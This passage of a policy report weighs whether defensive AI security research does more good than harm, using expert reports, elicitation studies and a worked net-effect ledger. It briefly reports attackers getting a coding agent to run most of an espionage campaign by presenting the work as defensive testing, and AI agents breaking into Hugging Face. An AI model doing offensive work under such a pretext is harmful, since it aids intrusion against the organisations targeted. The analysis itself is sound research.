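It is also doubtful how much of any reaction counts as defensive research doing harm by speeding up a race. The June order responded to hacking skills that Anthropic says it never trained for. Project Glasswing, which gave mostly American firms an early defensive advantage, is a closer match, but the evidence on national reactions is about the June order.

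The evidence of cause is weaker here than for missile defence or the missile gap. One president's public warning shows that the cut-off worried at least one ally, but almost all the known spending plans predate it. A jump in spending on domestic models in 2027 budgets may provide stronger evidence, but nearly every country lost access on the same day, so researchers would have few unaffected countries for comparison. The partners that regained access to Mythos early might be the best available comparison group, unless Washington chose them because they were already the least likely to build rivals to American models.

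## Expert judgement and attempts at an overall estimate

Attack counts, laboratory scores and historical cases each cover only part of the net effect, so someone has to weigh them together. Several expert bodies have considered whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, but few have considered whether research meant for defence does net harm.

### What expert bodies conclude

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing that question. Governments started this series of reports after a 2023 summit on AI safety, and more than 100 experts advised on the 2026 edition. Bengio and colleagues write that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also help attackers' capabilities develop faster and shift the offence-defence balance, sometimes unpredictably. Well-meant research on resilience "may therefore inadvertently exacerbate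 risks". They leave open whether such work improves security overall, and say that policymakers, investors and researchers have to weigh this.

They give no probability for either outcome, partly because the benefits are as poorly documented as the harms. They found little concrete evidence on how well societal resilience measures work against AI risks.

They are also unsure whether AI helps cyberattackers or defenders more. They think the answer depends partly on who gets access to models, the research that governments and companies fund, and the standards that apply to AI tools. A power company needs assurance that an AI security tool is reliable before installing it, while an attacker can try one without it. They judge that AI very likely contributed to the recent rise in phishing, but that other factors mattered more for the rise in data theft.

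The report appeared in February 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. Bengio and colleagues then knew of no AI system that had carried out a complete attack outside a laboratory without human help. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, so that finding is out of date. Their uncertainty about the net effect has held up better, because defenders also gained much stronger tools in those months.

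*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, concludes that there is no single answer to how AI will affect this balance. In the longer paper behind it, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage, nine that defenders do, and 48 claims about the nature of cyber conflict. He then considered how AI might change each of them and listed 44 likely effects. The equal number of arguments does not show that the two sides are evenly matched, because he did not judge whether the original arguments were right.

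Lohn thinks the question is too broad. If AI made every kind of cyber work cheaper, defenders might save more because they spend more than attackers, but attackers could use their savings to launch more attacks. Those attacks might steal more data while causing fewer long shutdowns of critical systems. Whether attackers had gained would then depend on which kind of damage matters more.

He predicts that AI will probably make software and networks harder to attack, as long as defenders can keep up with the discovery of new flaws. He worries most about AI becoming very good at finding flaws, and about organisations failing to use the defensive tools they have. Many updates require restarting a system, for instance, so he recommends funding live patching, which repairs software while it runs.

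Lohn also recommends rewarding developers for reliability rather than originality. Defenders have to do many simple tasks, such as changing settings and installing updates, without mistakes, while attackers can tolerate errors but need new ideas. If he is right, research on making AI dependable at routine work would help defenders more than research on finding unusual flaws. This is a plausible way to reduce the help that research gives attackers, but he supports it with argument rather than data.

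Caleb Withers reached a less hopeful conclusion in a report for the Center for a New American Security. According to the center's summary (CNAS, 2025), he argues that AI has historically benefited defenders, but that more autonomous future models could tip the balance towards attackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre sees an advantage for defenders at present and wants them to keep pace with attackers in adopting AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, it found that current models' attacks are noisy and fairly easy to detect.

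These bodies broadly agree that the outcome depends on how quickly defenders adapt, but that leaves the size of the net effect open. Their judgements also concern AI in general, and companies would have built most of it without any defensive research.

### What surveys have asked security experts

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking security experts whether defensive AI research does more good than harm. Bengio and colleagues cite a World Economic Forum survey of 409 people in 57 countries, but it asked how well prepared respondents thought their countries were for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Someone could feel well prepared and still believe that defensive research had helped attackers.

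Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a much more precise question, about attackers only, in a small pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*. They invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and seven answered every question. The experts imagined a criminal group that had already tricked its way into a large American company and now needed working malware. They then looked at five hacking exercises, ranging from easy to hard, from a benchmark called Cybench.

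For each exercise, the researchers asked experts to estimate "the probability of success of the malicious actor in creating malware using the LLM" (language model). The experts had to assume that the exercise was the hardest one the model could solve and that the criminals had got around any safeguards. The researchers told the experts that the criminals would succeed 25% of the time without a model.

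The experts estimated that the models of the time would raise this from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to 40–65%. They disagreed widely, and the researchers excluded two people who had misunderstood the question. The 25% starting point came from professional forecasters, not from records of real attacks, and may have influenced the answers. The study covers one step of one kind of attack, and the models it describes, such as OpenAI's o1, are now far behind the best.

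### Splitting an attack into steps

Later that year the group extended the method to whole attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. They calculated the expected yearly loss in each as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

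An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. With five steps that each succeed 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 17% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the attack succeeds about 33% of the time. Moderate help at every step can therefore nearly double the number of successful attacks.

The researchers approached 43 security experts, and nine took part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, each expert had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI ability. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) explains that the procedure collects a range as well as a best guess, to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discussed their answers and estimated everything again.

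Doing this for all nine scenarios would have taken too much of the experts' time, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimate the effects of AI by simulating five experts. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated loss was higher when attackers used the AI systems of 2025 than when they used little or no AI. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, and fell for espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large firms. Part of that fall is an artefact, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which removed some very large losses from the average.

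In the ransomware scenario, the simulated and human experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human experts estimated an increase in total loss more than ten times as large as the simulated experts did.

Such gaps arise because the formula multiplies four quantities. If one expert thinks that AI raises each quantity by 20% and another thinks that it raises each by 60%, the first expects losses to roughly double, while the second expects them to reach about six and a half times their original level. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

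The study also measures something broader than offensive spillover. It compares attackers who use AI with attackers who use almost none, so its estimate includes everything they gain from ordinary commercial models. It holds defences constant, so it cannot give a net effect. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how much AI helps defenders find a flaw, write a fix and get users to install it. Landolt and colleagues included those steps in their game, but their estimates also came from simulated experts.

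### How a study of dangerous virology treated benefits

In October 2014 the United States government paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on pathogens. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reports that the government then gave the consultancy Gryphon Scientific a $1.1 million contract to assess the research's risks and benefits.

The resulting study covered modified influenza viruses and coronaviruses. As Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, who led it, explained, the team divided the work into three tasks:

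- a quantitative assessment of biosafety, which concerns accidents;
- a semi-quantitative assessment of biosecurity, which concerns theft and misuse;
- a benefit assessment, which he did not describe as quantitative.

The benefit assessment drew partly on interviews, according to Gryphon Scientific's *Interview Guides for Risk and Benefit Analysis of Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), which includes questions for public health officials and people who monitor influenza. Interviews can reveal which vaccines or warning systems depend on an experiment, but turning the answers into an estimate of lives saved is much harder. If the risks are given as numbers and the benefits as descriptions, nobody can subtract one from the other, so the government's advisers still had to make a judgement. The National Institutes of Health also commissioned a separate ethical analysis, according to NSABB (2016),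 the biosecurity advisory board that had to recommend a policy.

Casagrande's team estimated how much risk research on the modified pathogens added compared with research on natural ones, and this part of the design would transfer well to AI. A study of AI-assisted flaw hunting could compare it with the flaw hunting that people already do, instead of counting every attack on a published flaw as harm from the AI. The interview guides also cover "research proliferation", which is close to the worry that one country's defensive AI programme will prompt others to start their own.

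Software security has an advantage over virology here, since the benefits and harms of research both come largely from its effect on cyberattacks. Researchers could in principle compare the number of attacks that a programme prevents with the number it causes.

### A simple ledger

Even with invented numbers, a formula can show which missing figure matters most. The net effect of a piece of defensive research is

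net = u × B − k × O − R

Here B is the protection the research could provide if everyone used it, and u is the share that people adopt. O is what attackers gain, and k is the share of that gain they would not have made without the research. R is the harm from a faster race.

Suppose B is 100, u is 0.6, O is 80, k is 0.2 and R is 10. The protection is worth 60, the added harm from attackers is 16, and the net effect is +34. If attackers have fewer other ways to get the same help, so that k is 0.7, the added harm from the same tool rises to 56 and the net effect falls to −6.

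The table shows how far each entry would have to move, with the others unchanged, before the +34 became negative.

| Entry | Value in the example | Net effect turns negative if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Possible protection (B) | 100 | below about 43 |
| Share adopted (u) | 0.6 | below 0.26 |
| Attackers' gain (O) | 80 | above 250 |
| Counterfactual share (k) | 0.2 | above 0.625 |
| Cost of a faster race (R) | 10 | above 44 |

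B should include only protection that defenders would not have had without the research. If vendors would soon have fixed half of the flaws anyway, B in the example is 50, and the net effect is only +4. Discounting the attackers' gain in this way but not the protection makes the research look better than it is.

The entries can also move together. For software flaws, k and B both depend on the chance r that attackers would have found a flaw on their own. If they would have found it anyway, publishing it teaches them little, so k is roughly 1 − r. Fixing it also prevents more attacks, so B is larger. Let B be 125 × r, which gives the original 100 when r is 0.8. The net effect is then

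0.6 × 125r − 80 × (1 − r) − 10 = 155r − 90

At r = 0.8 the net effect is +34, as before. At r = 0.3, k is 0.7 and the net effect is −43.5 instead of −6, because the protection has also shrunk. In this example, the research helps only if attackers would have found more than about 58% of the flaws themselves. If they exploit the published flaws much less, so that O is 8 instead of 80, the threshold falls to about 22%.

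### Filling in the ledger for the three strands

The evidence supplies a few figures for software security and very few for the other strands.

| Entry | Software security | Forecasting | Manipulation detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible protection (B) | Positive: about 36 more published flaws a month at a typical firm with early access | Probably positive for routine planning, unknown in a crisis | Positive: people followed manipulative suggestions 18 points less often in one small trial |
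| Share adopted (u) | From about 26% of known exploited flaws in organisations to nearly 100% on a vendor's own servers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Attackers' gain (O) | Positive, but no detectable rise in exploited flaws at the firms with early access | Probably near zero | Positive for evading a filter, probably near zero for training |
| Counterfactual share (k) | Roughly 20–94%, depending on rediscovery | Matters little if O is near zero | Probably low for training, high for evading a particular filter |
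| Cost of a faster race (R) | Unknown, probably small so far | Unknown, even in sign | No evidence, probably near zero |
| **Net effect** | Probably positive, unclear for slow updaters | Unknown | Probably positive but small, on weak evidence |
| **What could reverse the sign** | k or u | R | O, if people trust a filter too much |

**Software security.** The range for k comes from the rediscovery rates. RAND's estimate of 5.76% a year implies that about 94% of what attackers learn from a published flaw is counterfactual, and the 80% assumed for the PHP flaws implies about 20%. Both are rough upper limits, because another defender might have published the same flaw. The invented example changes sign inside this range, so the choice of k could reverse a real result too. The main reason to expect a positive sign is that O seems small, since attackers used very few of the extra flaws that Mosk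 counted.

O could grow if AI removes the shortage of skilled attackers. In the 2025 espionage campaign that Woodward and Rogoyski describe, a group linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work against about 30 organisations. The tools around it were simple and largely open source, which suggests that the general model provided most of the help. But the attackers got the model to do the work by presenting it as defensive security testing. A company that lets its models help defenders has to judge who is a defender, and attackers can exploit its mistakes.

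Adoption varies widely. Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before the model's public release, according to Landolt and colleagues, and many Firefox users receive such fixes automatically. In the British government survey that Murphy and Stone cite, only 19% of businesses had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. For a firm that rarely updates, u may be close to zero, so the total for software as a whole can be positive even if many firms are worse off.

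**Forecasting.** The formula needs a change for this strand, because a forecast that nobody reads can't speed up a race. Adoption multiplies both the benefit and the racing cost, which gives

net = u × (B − R) − k × O

If attackers gain almost nothing, more adoption makes the net effect larger but can't change its sign, which depends on whether B is greater than R. In the formal models, the same forecast could make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on what leaders believed before they read it. R could even be negative if the forecast slowed the race, which would be a further benefit.

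Whether forecasting research does net good or net harm is unknown mainly for forecasts about rivals and powerful technologies. Routine forecasts are easier to judge, and Bengio and colleagues report evidence that AI can make disaster forecasting and response faster and more accurate.

**Manipulation detection.** The 18-point reduction comes from a trial in which the researchers set up the warnings, so it doesn't show how many people would choose to use them. Other protections have done worse. Bengio and colleagues report that labelling content as AI-generated has not proved effective at reducing manipulation, and that people who know a lot about AI or use it often are as likely to be deceived as other people.

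Estimates can easily count evasion twice, as lost protection and as added harm. A scam message that gets past a filter does about as much harm as it would have done without one, so evasion alone can at most cancel the filter's benefit. The filter does net harm only if people trust a message more because the filter let it through. Suppose that 10 of every 100 people who receive a scam message fall for it when there is no filter, and 12 of every 100 when the message has passed one. A filter that lets through 20% of the messages reduces the victims from 10 to 2.4 for every 100 messages sent. If scammers test their messages until 89% get through, there are 10.7 victims, slightly more than without the filter.

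The entry for attackers' gain would also be larger if the strand included research that measures persuasion, such as the reward model built by Hackenburg and colleagues.

### Why the three results cannot be added

The software entries are counts of flaws and attacks, the forecasting entries concern decisions, and the manipulation entries are counts of suggestions that people followed. Adding them would require a common unit, such as money. Murray and colleagues express the damage from cyberattacks in dollars, but nobody has a credible dollar figure for a slightly higher chance of war between two nuclear powers.

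Even if all the effects were measured in the same units, the least certain one could determine whether the total is positive or negative. Suppose that software security is worth +34, manipulation detection +3, and a war −100,000. A forecasting tool that changes the probability of that war by a tenth of a percentage point would add or subtract 100, making the total +137 or −63. Nobody knows whether the tool would make war less or more likely, and better data on software flaws would not settle that.

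The strands also affect each other. A forecast that a rival is close could lead a government to keep its best flaw-finding model for its own firms, which would change the adoption and the racing cost in the software column. A more capable general model would raise k × O in some places by making attackers better at using published work, and lower it in others by giving them the same help without that work. Because the three columns share some causes, estimating each separately would count part of the effect of AI progress more than once.
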